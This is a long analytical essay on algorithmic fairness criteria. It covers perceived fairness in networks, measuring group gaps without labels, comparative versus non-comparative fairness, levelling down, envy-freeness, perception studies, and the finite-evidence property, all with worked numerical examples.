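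Homophily can still produce a gap under demographic parity if the groups differ in size, because it gives members of the larger group more links. Suppose A is 80 per cent of the population, links within a group are three times as likely as links between groups, and members of A have 13 neighbours each while members of B have 7. If the rule accepts 10 per cent of each group, visibility is about 33 per cent in A and 53 per cent in B. So Charpentier is right that a gap can exist alongside parity, but in this example the minority looks more content.

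He also reports a simulation in which the perceived gap grows almost linearly with homophily while the real gap stays close to zero. But the outcome model he describes would put the groups' average outcomes about 23 percentage points apart, because it gives 70 per cent of the weight to a random score that averages 2/3 in group A and 1/3 in group B. The simulation therefore can't confirm a theorem about demographic parity. Under that model, the perceived gap should also be largest without homophily, when most members of A outscore their neighbours and most members of B do not. In the published version, Charpentier notes that the simulations do not impose exact parity and that the perceived gap may fall when homophily is high.

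### Popular people and overlapping circles

Charpentier's Proposition 4.2 equates two averages that can differ, as an earlier example showed. The first is the acceptance rate that people see in their neighbourhoods, averaged over people, and the second is the acceptance rate at the end of a randomly chosen link. If one accepted person knows four rejected people, who know nobody else, the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.5. The error comes from an intermediate step in the proof, which drops the weights that count each person once for every link they have.

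The proposition also implies that when accepted people have more links than average, people on average see a higher acceptance rate than the true one. This can also fail when the average is over people. Suppose two rejected people each know the same four accepted people, and 20 other rejected people form ten isolated pairs. The accepted people have two links each, while the average is about 1.4. The first two people see only acceptances and everyone else sees none, so the average acceptance rate people see is 2/26, or 8 per cent, while the true rate is 4/26, or 15 per cent. The published version states the result only for the average over links, where it is correct.

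The preprint also claims that clustering in a network makes perceptions more uniform. A network is clustered when a person's friends tend to know each other. Charpentier claims that among networks in which everyone keeps the same number of links, more clustering never increases the variance of people's judgements.

Six people are enough for a counterexample. They form a ring, so each person has two friends who don't know each other, and three people in a row are accepted. Of the three rejected people, the two on the ends object and the one in the middle does not, so four of the six are content and the variance is 2/9. If the links are rearranged into two separate triangles, one with two accepted people and the other with one, everyone still has two friends, but those friends now know each other. All three rejected people object, and the variance rises to 1/4. The published version is weaker.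 If the new neighbourhood averages are mixtures of the old ones, then the averages (rather than the judgements) become no more spread out.

### Measuring group gaps without group labels

Computing a group's visibility requires knowing who belongs to it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that organisations often lack this information because privacy rules restrict its collection or people decline to provide it. The usual substitute is to infer membership from a proxy such as a person's address. Another is to infer it from whom a person is linked to, since people who share a sensitive attribute are often linked (homophily).

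Liu, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, use the links to measure inequality of outcomes between groups without assigning anyone to a group. Their method works as follows:

1. Represent each person as a point, placing linked people close together.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair from the positions of their points.
3. Replace each person's outcome with an average over the whole population that gives more weight to similar people.
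4. Measure how unequal these averages are, using an inequality index from economics.

If similarity were 1 within each true group and 0 between groups, step 3 would give everyone their group's average, and step 4 would give the ordinary inequality between groups. For example, dividing the chain in the middle gives groups A and B, which both have an average outcome of 1/3, so the inequality between them is zero. Visibility at radius 1 still differs between these groups because it measures who is in a position to complain rather than who got a place.

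Dwork and colleagues treat similar people as alike in merit and say they should receive similar decisions. In this method, similar people probably belong to the same social group, and good outcomes should instead be spread across dissimilar people.

The main risk is that people also form links for reasons unrelated to the sensitive attribute, such as a shared hobby. Liu, Do and colleagues derive bounds on the resulting error for a simple case with two equal groups and positive outcomes for half the population. Let D be the true inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, p the strength of the sensitive attribute in the similarities, and q a limit on the combined strength of everything else. The measured inequality then lies between

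(p / (p + q))² · D and D + (q / (p + q))² · (1 − D)

Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other have positive outcomes, so D is 0.16. If p and q are equal, the method may return anything from 0.04 to 0.37. Even when the groups are equal, it may return as much as 0.25, because it may be measuring inequality between people with different hobbies.

Liu, Do and colleagues tested the method on networks for which they had group labels. One consisted of 1,222 American political blogs, linked when one cited the other. They began with an allocation that gave positive labels to only one political side, then changed as few labels as possible while requiring everyone's weighted average to exceed a minimum. Setting the highest feasible minimum reduced inequality between liberal and conservative blogs from 0.85 to 0.04 and required changing 32 per cent of the labels. On an email network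 from a European research institution, inequality between departments fell from 2.45 to 0.09, with 29 per cent of the labels changed.

In a third test, the task was to recommend music while showing each artist equally to different groups of users. On a network of Last.fm users in Asia, who tend strongly to connect with others from their own country, the method gave a better trade-off between equality and useful recommendations than equalising exposure across all individuals. It did worse than a method that used each user's country, and about as well as one that first sorted users into communities.

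On the music service Deezer, where the groups were men and women, the method did no better than equalising across individuals. Liu, Do and colleagues attribute this to the network being sparse. But the links were also almost unrelated to gender, with a correlation of 0.02, where 1 is complete segregation, so more links of the same kind would probably not have helped. They note that gender tends to be a weaker source of homophily than race, age or religion, which makes it a difficult case for any method of this kind.

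Similarity can also come from sources other than a network of acquaintances. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, connect people according to how the model learns from their data. Each person's data has a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to fit that person better, and people in the same group may have similar gradients. Luo and Liu use the resulting graph as a soft grouping and report that it substantially improves fairness between groups with little loss of accuracy. The method needs no social network, but it still depends on an unobserved attribute being reflected in something observable.

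## Whether fairness is always a matter of comparison

Demographic parity, similarity-based fairness and fairness visibility all compare people or groups with each other. Ben-David and colleagues hold that every fairness criterion must do so. Under their Postulate 1, a criterion that judges a decision rule on a population has to meet two conditions:

1. If everyone in the population has the same features, the criterion calls every rule fair.
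2. If two rules make the same decisions for everyone who occurs in the population, the criterion gives both rules the same verdict.

Features are the information about a person that a rule can use to make a decision, so people with identical features count as one kind of person. A rule has to treat them alike, or at least give them the same chance of each outcome.

In the motivating example, a university rejects an applicant, who then graduates with distinction from a similar institution. This suggests that the university misjudged her, but a misjudgement may be just a mistake. Ben-David and colleagues think her claim of unfairness becomes more convincing if she can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades and test scores.

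### The argument for the postulate

The argument has three premises:

1. A decision about one person can be right or wrong by itself, but it is fair or unfair only in relation to decisions about other people.
2. If everyone has the same features, there is nobody relevantly different to compare with.
3. The people one compares must belong to the population under assessment.

Premises 1 and 2 lead to the first condition, and premises 1 and 3 lead to the second. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, since the rule cannot distinguish between people with the same features. Premises 1 and 3 are open to dispute.

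The example of the applicant supports premise 1 less than it seems to. Her friend's success might be what makes her rejection unfair, or it might only be evidence of something else that does, such as the university's failure to read her application. The university would still have failed to read it if the friend had never applied. In that case, comparison is a way of detecting the unfairness, and she could detect it equally well from an admissions officer's email saying that nobody read her application.

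The two conditions are also weaker than premise 1, so they do not fully capture comparison. For example, a criterion could count every rule as fair when everyone has the same features, and otherwise count a rule as unfair whenever it rejects a qualified person. This criterion meets both conditions but never compares decisions about different people.

Masrour and colleagues' four axioms require no comparison either, since a person who objects to every rejection satisfies them all.

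### Wrongs that need no comparison

Joel Feinberg described the opposing idea in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). Non-comparative justice gives people what they are due regardless of how others fare, while comparative justice depends on how they fare relative to others. For example, a court that convicts an innocent defendant wrongs that defendant even if it convicts every other innocent defendant too. Some questions involve both kinds of justice. *Desert holistic and individualistic* (2014) argues that desert has comparative aspects and does not depend only on facts about the deserving person.

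Ben-David and colleagues treat whether a single decision is correct as a question of non-comparative justice, and say they use "fairness" in a narrow sense. They do not deny that non-comparative wrongs exist, so part of the disagreement is about what the word "fairness" should cover.

John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) defends the narrow sense. Broome distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving that person something. He holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If one pupil's claim to tutoring is twice as strong as another's and there are nine hours to share, a fair division gives the first pupil six hours and the second three. Giving neither pupil any tutoring is also fair, because it leaves both claims equally unmet. Broome can still call this a bad decision, because meeting claims also matters and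 fairness is only one consideration among several.

On this account, a bank that rejects everyone is not unfair, but it fails people who had a claim to a loan. The usual comparative definitions would not reveal this failure, because a rule that rejects everyone satisfies all of them.

Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, propose a definition that would reveal it. An auditor decides what treatment a(x) each person x ought to receive, and a rule h is fair if

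|h(x) − a(x)| < ε for every person x

where ε is a small tolerance. (They allow other measures of distance.) This definition violates Postulate 1. If everyone has the same features and the bank rejects them all, the rule is unfair whenever the auditor would have accepted them.

Telukunta and Nadendla prove that a rule close to a fair auditor's judgements is itself approximately fair in the similarity-based sense. Suppose the auditor gives any two similar applicants chances of acceptance that differ by at most 0.05, and the bank stays within 0.1 of the auditor for each applicant. The bank's chances for the two then differ by at most 0.25, which is the auditor's 0.05 plus 0.1 for each applicant. They also claim the converse, but it is false, because a bank that rejects everyone treats similar applicants alike, however many of them the auditor would have accepted. Their proof shows instead that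 a rule close enough to an unfair auditor's judgements is also unfair.

Giving people roughly what they merit ensures that similar people are treated similarly, but similar treatment does not ensure that anybody gets what they merit. The weakness of the non-comparative definition is that somebody must know what each person merits. Telukunta and Nadendla accept that the auditor may be biased, and devote part of their paper to finding unbiased auditors.

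### Comparison with a person who does not exist

Counterfactual fairness challenges premise 3. It compares a person with a hypothetical twin from the other group, and the population may not include anyone like this twin.

Suppose a letting agency's rule is to accept anyone from group A and reject anyone from group B. One month, all its applicants belong to group B and have the same income and references, and the agency rejects them all. It would have accepted any of them had they belonged to group A, so the rule violates counterfactual fairness. But the applicants all have the same features, so the postulate implies that the rule is fair under every fairness criterion.

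The example also violates the second condition. A rule that rejects both groups makes the same decisions about these applicants, yet it is counterfactually fair. Ben-David and colleagues cite the paper by Kusner and colleagues but do not cover counterfactual fairness in their review of existing definitions.

It is hard to believe that the agency became fair because nobody from group A applied that month. British law allows hypothetical comparisons. The Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than one treats "or would treat" others.

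One could defend the postulate by counting everyone who might have applied as part of the population. Ben-David and colleagues take a similar approach in one of their scores for individuals, which counts a person as mistreated if a suitable comparison exists among all possible people, including "hypothetical" ones. They warn that this may be overly conservative. This approach also does not reproduce counterfactual fairness, because only a causal model can identify which of the possible people is the applicant's twin. In Kusner and colleagues' insurance example, the twin of a customer with a red car may well drive a car of another colour.

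### Levelling down

In the chain of six equally qualified applicants, rejecting everyone ends all complaints.

| Places go to | Who objects at radius 1 | Rejected although an equal got in | Qualified but without a place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a2 and b3 | a1, a3, b2 | 4 | 4 |
| a2 only | a1, a3 | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody | Nobody | 0 | 6 |
| Everybody | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Levelling down means removing an inequality by making the better-off worse off without making anyone better off. Giving nobody a place is as good as giving everybody one under the comparisons in the second and third columns. The two differ only in the last column, which involves no comparison.

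Ben-David and colleagues recognise the problem. One of their measures of unfairness is the smallest share of decisions that must change to make a rule fair. In the chain, the smallest change is to reject a2 and b3, the only two people accepted, because accepting everybody else would take four changes. The measure is therefore 2/6, although the rule mistreats four people out of six. In a similar example, Ben-David and colleagues note that the original rule was better for one person and worse for nobody.

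Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that levelling down is common when developers enforce fairness between groups. They imagine a system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first change some uncertain predictions for Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. Suppose the system now catches 70 per cent of cases among Black patients and 80 per cent among white patients, and the developers will not accept more false alarms. They can still equalise the rates by changing predictions for white patients from high to low risk. The system then misses another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient benefits.

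Developers can do this unintentionally. A criterion such as equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same rate but does not set that rate, so developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the least certain predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have uncertain predictions. Raising the worse-off group's rate a little and lowering the other's a little therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group's rate all the way. Fairness reports often give only the gap between the groups, so readers cannot see that one group's rate fell.

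Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, narrowing the gap between groups raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's. This does not prove levelling down, since the loss to one group may have been necessary for the gain to the other. To test this, they used Adult, an income dataset on which an ordinary model makes positive predictions much less often for women than for men. They raised the women's rate to its level under demographic parity without changing the men's rate, which showed that the reduction for men had been unnecessary for the women's gain.

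That conclusion depends on positive decisions being unlimited. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down from losses that limited resources make unavoidable. If a university has only two places, moving one from a2 to b1 harms a2 but helps b1, so it is not levelling down. Leaving both places empty would be levelling down, because it helps no one.

Some measures even reward levelling down. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) criticises one that considers only how groups perform relative to each other. By this measure, a model with true positive rates of 50 and 60 per cent for its worst-off and best-off groups would count as fairer than one with rates of 55 and 75 per cent, even though the second model is better for both groups.

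### Replies to the levelling-down objection

Derek Parfit used levelling down as an objection to the view that equality is good in itself. If that view is right, abolishing public housing that only some people have would be an improvement in one respect, even though the tenants would lose their homes and nobody would gain.

Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several, so they can accept that abolishing the housing would be better in terms of equality but much worse overall. This answers the charge that egalitarians must favour levelling down, but critics deny that abolishing the housing would be better in *any* respect, because it would be better for nobody. Larry Temkin rejects their assumption that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. He argues that it would be bad in one respect if the wicked fared better than the saintly, even if this were worse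 for nobody. Christiano and Braynen, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, instead revise the principle of equality so that it favours outcomes in which everyone is better off.

Levelling down can also have good effects later. In 2004, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had decided whether the state could exclude same-sex couples. The measure was temporary and supported the couples' cause. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, had closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, and in 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson*. Both authorities ended up treating everyone alike, so a criterion based only on the resulting decisions cannot distinguish the two cases. They differ in their purpose and in their message to the people whom the earlier policy had excluded.

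Mittelstadt and colleagues think such justifications rarely apply in machine learning. Developers seldom ask what social purpose the loss to one group serves, and accurate cancer screening is not a privilege that some patients hold by depriving others. A developer might lower a model's accuracy for a company's most profitable customers to pressure the company into improving the model for everyone, but this would be a deliberate tactic rather than a by-product of choosing a model.

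Another reply is to change the criterion. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to have at least a certain rate of positive decisions, precision or recall. Lowering the better-off group's rate does not help satisfy such a constraint. On the Adult dataset, as they raised the minimum rate of positive predictions, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. However, this approach lost more accuracy for the same degree of equality.

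The minimum has to apply to each group directly. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) considers criteria inspired by sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough. If the criterion only requires the *share* of people with enough to be equal across groups, a developer can satisfy it by lowering that share everywhere. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) rules out such levelling down by keeping the comparison between groups and adding a baseline for each group, below which its outcomes may not fall.

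Minimum rate constraints conflict with Postulate 1. Suppose all patients have the same features and the system classifies them all as low risk. It catches no cases, so it violates any minimum on recall, even though there is nobody to compare the patients with. Ben-David and colleagues could answer that the minimum protects patients' welfare rather than fairness, and that a hospital should insist on both. That answer is consistent, but it means that a rule can meet every fairness requirement while serving everyone it affects badly.

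### When people want different things

Comparison also requires a view of which treatment is better. Envy-freeness takes this view from the people concerned, by requiring that nobody prefers another person's treatment to their own. Balcan, Dick and colleagues applied it to machine learning in *Envy-Free Classification* (2019), with an eye to decisions that have many possible outcomes, such as which advertisement to show somebody. If uₓ measures how much person x likes a treatment, the requirement for every pair of people is

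uₓ(h(x)) ≥ uₓ(h(x′))

When there are only two outcomes and everyone hopes for acceptance, requiring that no one envy anyone else is too demanding. Person x envies x′ whenever x's chance of acceptance, h(x), is lower than h(x′). The requirement therefore holds only if everyone has the same chance, however much their qualifications differ.

Kim, Korolova and colleagues combine envy-freeness with the Lipschitz condition in *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2020). For every pair x and x′, there must be some treatment p such that

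- p differs from the treatment of x′ by no more than d(x, x′), and
- x likes their own treatment at least as much as p.

Suppose a hospital hires two equally qualified nurses, one who wants day shifts and one who wants night shifts, and gives each the shift they want. The nurses are at distance zero but receive different treatment, so the hospital violates the Lipschitz condition. It satisfies the preference-informed condition, because p can be the other nurse's shift and each nurse prefers their own.

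Any envy-free rule satisfies the new condition in this way. So does any rule that meets the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, because p can then be x's own treatment. If everyone cares only about being accepted, the new condition is no weaker than the Lipschitz condition. It then requires h(x) ≥ h(x′) − d(x, x′), and applying this in both directions gives |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

Neither definition prevents levelling down, since two nurses whom the hospital turns away have no reason to envy each other. Both definitions fit Postulate 1 as long as they compare only people who occur in the population. A version for groups in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) may not fit, because it again makes a comparison with treatment that perhaps nobody receives. It tests whether members of one group would expect to do better if the algorithm treated them as members of another, while the distribution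 of their own traits stayed the same. Counterfactual fairness instead recomputes whatever traits the group influences.

### Do people judge by comparison?

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, tested whether people judge a division by comparing themselves with others or by the size of their own share. They paid 150 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure, which the pirates could value differently. Each participant judged ten divisions. Some were envy-free, some were proportional (each pirate received at least a quarter of the treasure's total value to that pirate), and some only came close to one of these standards.

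The experiment had five versions, each with 30 participants. In some versions, participants said whether their share was acceptable, and in others they chose between keeping it and swapping with another pirate. The versions also differed in what participants saw. The percentages below follow from the accuracy that Hosseini and colleagues report for always predicting the most common answer.

| Participants saw | Choice | Accepted or kept their share |
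| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own share | Acceptable or not | 69% |
| Everyone's share | Acceptable or not | 81% |
| Everyone's share | Keep or swap | 34% |
| Everyone's share and how others valued it | Acceptable or not | 65% |
| Everyone's share and how others valued it | Keep or swap | 28% |

The question participants were asked made the biggest difference to their answers. When they said whether their share was acceptable, its value was generally the best predictor. When they could swap, the best predictor was how much they would gain. They kept envy-free shares significantly more often than merely proportional ones, but did not find them acceptable significantly more often. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that people have no clear preference for either kind of standard.

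The option to swap is a doubtful measure of fairness, because people can want a larger share even when they think the division is fair. Participants who saw only their own valuations made 190 of the 224 available swaps that, by those valuations, would benefit them at another pirate's expense. Those who could see the others' valuations made 134 of 187, a significantly smaller proportion.

The answers about acceptability are more informative. Hosseini and colleagues report that seeing everyone's share made people more content, on the strength of the rise from 69 to 81 per cent. However, the two groups judged different mixtures of divisions, and only those who saw nothing but their own share had to judge deliberately small ones. For the three types of division that both groups judged, the difference was not significant. There is thus no good evidence that knowing what others received changed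 whether people found their own share acceptable, which is awkward for the view that fairness judgements are always comparative. (The tests treat each participant's ten answers as independent, so even the significant results are less certain than they look.)

A fair share still depends on how many people there are, since a quarter is the right share only if there are four pirates. It therefore differs from what Feinberg thought a person could be due regardless of others. But requiring that everyone get a fair share does rule out levelling down. If the pirates threw all the treasure overboard, nobody would envy anybody, but nobody would have a quarter of its value. Envy-freeness guarantees a proportional share only when the pirates hand out everything, as they did in every division in the experiment.

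People may also compare outcomes without envy. *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) cites bargaining experiments by Herreiner and Puppe in which a dislike of unequal outcomes mattered more than envy. Someone who envies nobody may still consider a division unfair because she received more than the others.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked about comparisons between groups instead of between individuals. Participants read about a hospital's cancer prediction system and two racial groups, A and B. The 28 questions varied how accurate a model was when trained on each group alone, and how much training data each group had. In one question, the separate models were 88 per cent accurate for A and 78 per cent for B. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems on a seven-point scale:

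- 88 per cent accuracy for both groups
- 83 per cent for both
- 88 per cent for A and 78 per cent for B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it higher than a system that gave both groups the average accuracy, and this result was statistically significant. The study does not firmly establish that they preferred it to a system that gave both groups the higher accuracy, because the p-value for that comparison was below 0.1 in only three of four cases.

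Even a tie would be surprising, because moving from the unequal system to 88 per cent for both groups helps B without making A worse off, and so improves both equality and patients' welfare. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point and accepted differences that seemed to reflect how hard each group's cases were to predict. The results for training data partly support this. When a group had more data but lower accuracy, which suggests that its cases were harder, participants rated the unequal system significantly higher in three of four comparisons. When the group with more data also had higher accuracy, the ratings did not differ significantly.

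These participants seem to have judged each group partly by what was achievable for that group, not only by comparison with the other. But they were mostly young people with some technical background. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and Tong and colleagues excluded another 109, leaving 85. They excluded some people for giving nearly the same rating to everything, but someone who thought that differences between the groups had no bearing on fairness might also answer that way.

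## Finite evidence and the identification of who was wronged

Postulate 1 makes every fairness criterion comparative, whether it concerns groups or individuals. Ben-David and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by how much one has to know to prove a rule unfair. A rejected applicant who can point to an accepted one with lower grades needs no further data, whereas someone who complains that a university accepts too few women has to know about everyone who applied.

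Their condition is the k-finite evidence property. A criterion has it if, whenever it judges a rule h unfair on a population P, some set K of at most k members of P meets this condition:

for every population P′ that contains K, and every rule h′ that agrees with h on K, the criterion judges h′ unfair on P′

Such a set K is an evidence set. It proves unfairness no matter who else joins or leaves the population or what the rule decides about them. An evidence set needs at least two people with different features. If it contained only one person, P′ could consist of that person alone, and Postulate 1 makes every rule fair on that population.

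### How many people a proof takes

Under similarity-based fairness, two people are enough to show that a rule is unfair. If their decisions differ by more than L times the distance between them, adding other people cannot change that. Suppose L is 0.01 per exam point and a university accepts everyone with at least 60 points. An applicant with 59 points and one with 60 then form an evidence set, because their decisions differ by 1 and the condition allows a difference of at most 0.01. Ben-David and colleagues note that if people's features fill a connected region, such as every mark from 0 to 100, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition are accepting everybody and accepting nobody.

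Meritocratic fairness also has k = 2. In the version that forbids preferring a less qualified person, the evidence is a pair x and x′ with

q(x) < q(x′) and h(x) > h(x′)

Under the formula of Joseph and colleagues, two equally qualified people with different chances are evidence too.

This works only if a person's qualification does not depend on who else is in the population. That condition fails if people are ranked, as Ben-David and colleagues suggest, by the share of qualified people among those with the same features. Suppose 8 of 10 applicants with one credit history would repay a loan and 6 of 10 with another would, and a bank accepts only the second group. If ten more people with the first credit history apply, all of whom would default, that group's share falls to 8 in 20 and the violation disappears. The quality q in Joseph and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because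 it is a fixed fact about each applicant.

Ben-David and colleagues also propose their own criterion, the convexity requirement, and showing that a rule violates it can take more than two people. Each person is a point whose coordinates are their features. A rule is unfair if it rejects somebody whose features are a weighted average of the features of people it accepts. By Carathéodory's theorem, a point in d dimensions that is a weighted average of some set of points is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. Adding the rejected person gives k = d + 2.

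With two features, then, four people are enough. Suppose a university accepts applicants with exam and interview marks of (40, 90), (90, 40) and (80, 80), and rejects one with (70, 70), the average of the other three. She did not beat any of them on both marks, so she has no simple complaint against any of them. But whatever weights the university gives the two marks, her total is the average of their totals. It therefore could not accept all three and reject her by applying a cut-off to a weighted total.

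The justification for requiring convexity is weaker than the mathematics. Ben-David and colleagues say the requirement makes sense if higher feature values always make a person more likely to be qualified. But a university that accepts anyone with at least 90 on either mark never penalises a higher mark and still violates convexity, because it accepts (90, 10) and (10, 90) but rejects (50, 50). Conversely, a university that accepts only applicants with an average mark between 40 and 60 satisfies convexity but rejects all the best applicants.

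### Why group criteria have no evidence sets

Suppose a university accepts 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. If 40 more members of group B apply and all get in, the acceptance rate for B rises to 70 of 140 and demographic parity holds, even though no decision about the original 200 people has changed.

One can do the same with any finite set of people. For each person, add someone from the same group with the same target outcome and the opposite decision. If a group has no qualified or no unqualified members in the set, add one accepted and one rejected person of the missing kind. Each group now has an acceptance rate of 50 per cent among its qualified members, among its unqualified members and overall. The enlarged population satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, so the original set was not an evidence set for any of these criteria.

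Ben-David and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that adding or removing a single point can always switch the verdict on parity. In the example, adding any one person leaves a gap of at least 19 percentage points. The property fails because there is no limit on how many people one may add.

If the university rejected a qualified applicant, it made an error, but her case does not prove that it makes such errors more often in her group, which is what equal opportunity concerns.

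Computer scientists who verify software use properties with the same logical form as finite evidence. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) describes a safety property as one that forbids something bad that can be observed in finite time and that no later event can remedy. It is a k-safety property if the bad thing never involves more than k runs of a program. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) treats fairness as a 2-safety property, a condition on all pairs of inputs to a network.

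The difference matters in practice to anyone monitoring a system in use. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a monitor that compares each new decision with every earlier one. When similar people have been treated dissimilarly, it raises an alarm and lists them, and no later decision can cancel the violation. This monitor has to store all past decisions, whereas a monitor for group fairness needs only running statistics but gives a less definite answer. The group monitors that Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) developed in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* return an interval for the size of the gap between groups, with a confidence level, and revise it after each decision.

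### What counts as individual

A criterion's name does not always indicate whether it has the property. Zhao and Ng designed their score for individuals, but it compares each person with an average, so adding a neighbour can offset a discrepancy between that person and an existing neighbour.

*Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (Kamishima, 2023) separates individual from group criteria differently. It turns any group criterion into an individual one by comparing only people with the same non-sensitive features. The individual version of demographic parity requires people who differ only in their group to have the same chance of acceptance. Two such people with different chances prove a violation, so this criterion is individual by either test. Sufficiency requires that, among people who receive the same decision, the same share be qualified in each group. Its individual version still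 compares shares, which can change when people are added, so it is individual only by Kamishima's test.

A deeper objection is that neither test captures what people mean by being treated as an individual. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes an ideal of individual justice, under which people are judged on their own qualities and circumstances rather than on generalisations about their groups. It argues that individual fairness measures fail this ideal just as group measures do. Evidence sets do not solve this problem, because the marks and decisions of the applicants with 59 and 60 points are enough to prove a violation, whatever else is true of the two applicants. Finite evidence lets a particular person bring a complaint, but it does not ensure that anyone has considered their case.

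### Naming the mistreated

An evidence set shows that there is unfairness among its members, but not necessarily who was wronged. Ben-David and colleagues' Postulate 2 therefore requires a meaningful individual criterion to designate the mistreated people in each evidence set. It must designate at least one member but not all of them, because a person can be worse off only in comparison with someone else.

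The Lipschitz condition does not meet this requirement. It limits |h(x) − h(x′)|, which stays the same if x and x′ swap decisions, so a violation shows that two people were treated too differently but not which of them was wronged. Identifying that person takes an additional judgement, such as that acceptance is better than rejection, which would make the person with the lower chance of acceptance the mistreated one. Such a judgement is not always available. The hospital that gave two nurses the different shifts they wanted violated the Lipschitz condition, but neither nurse was worse off. If each person has their own ranking of the possible decisions, as Ben-David and colleagues allow, a pair like this can't serve as evidence under Postulate 2.

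The meritocratic and convexity criteria do identify who was wronged. Under the first, it is the better-qualified person with the lower chance, and under the second, it is the rejected person surrounded by accepted ones. The constraints in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* also identify this person, because a stakeholder can say that one person should do at least as well as another, and the first person is wronged if the rule violates this.

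| Criterion | People needed to prove a violation | Treats one decision as better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity-based | 2 | No |
| Meritocratic | 2 | Yes |
| Convexity, with d features | At most d + 2 | Yes |
| Demographic parity | No number is enough | No |
| Equalized odds | No number is enough | No |
| Equal opportunity | No number is enough | Yes |

The last column follows Ben-David and colleagues' classification. For group criteria, they ask whether swapping the labels 0 and 1 could change the verdict. Swapping them could change the verdict for equal opportunity, because that criterion would then compare how often unqualified people are rejected.

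### Six equals and two places

Suppose the six equally qualified applicants in the chain compete for exactly two places. Any choice of two leaves 2 × 4 = 8 pairs in which one applicant got in and an equally qualified one did not. Each pair is an evidence set under Joseph and colleagues' formula, and under similarity-based fairness if the metric measures only qualification. A university that simply picks two people is therefore unfair whichever two it picks.

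Two people are also enough to show a violation of the weaker meritocratic condition, which only forbids preferring the less qualified, yet all 15 choices satisfy it. So the finite evidence property is compatible with scarcity. Scarcity instead rules out giving equals the same yes-or-no decision while filling both places. The weaker condition avoids this conflict, but it also lets the university choose among equals by favouritism.

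A lottery for the two places satisfies even the stricter criteria because everyone has the same 1/3 chance. Joseph and colleagues, whose algorithms select one applicant in each round, rely on such lotteries. They point out that the best possible policy can be fair if it chooses at random among the applicants with the highest expected quality.

After the draw, however, there are again 8 pairs of equals with different results. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), which studies goods that arrive one at a time, distinguishes ex-ante fairness, which concerns what people can expect before the draw, from ex-post fairness, which concerns the outcomes the draw can produce. Giving each good to a random person is perfectly fair ex ante. But if a randomised method guarantees some degree of fairness in every outcome, a method without randomness can guarantee as much. This holds for the six equals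 because every outcome of the lottery is one of the same 15 choices.

Charpentier defines perceived fairness both for chances and for results, and the two definitions give different answers for the lottery. All six applicants are content with their chances, because each has the same 1/3 chance as their neighbours. When they judge by results, an average of 2.4 of the six object at radius 1.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* states its constraints in terms of chances, and acknowledges that this relaxes what stakeholders were asked. One of its examples comes from the 2018 US Open final, in which an umpire penalised Serena Williams for what she had said to him. James Blake tweeted that he had said worse without a penalty. If a stakeholder thinks Williams should be treated at least as well as Blake, a single harsher decision against her does not violate the constraint, but a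 tendency to judge her more harshly would, such as letting Blake off 80 per cent of the time and Williams 50 per cent.

This weakens the case for evidence sets. Their appeal is that a person can point to someone else's decision, as Blake did. But when a rule involves chance, the evidence consists of two people and their probabilities, which neither can see. A rejected applicant whose equally qualified friend got in cannot tell whether both had a chance of 1/3, or whether she had 0.1 and her friend 0.9. To find out, she would need to inspect the rule or estimate the rates from its decisions in many similar cases, as a group monitor does.

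Individual chances also do not describe a lottery completely. Six separate draws, each with a one-in-three chance of acceptance, satisfy the same criteria as drawing two of six names from a hat, but they would fill exactly two places only about 33 per cent of the time.

### Can other people excuse a pair?

Under the finite evidence property, nothing about anybody outside an evidence set can justify how the rule treated the people in it. This is a strong requirement, but there is a good argument for it. Most excuses for treating two people differently concern those two people, for instance that one had a better reference or applied late. The property allows such excuses, because they belong in the features or the metric. It does not allow an institution to answer a specific complaint with an average, for example by telling a woman who lost out to a weaker male candidate that it hires plenty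 of women.

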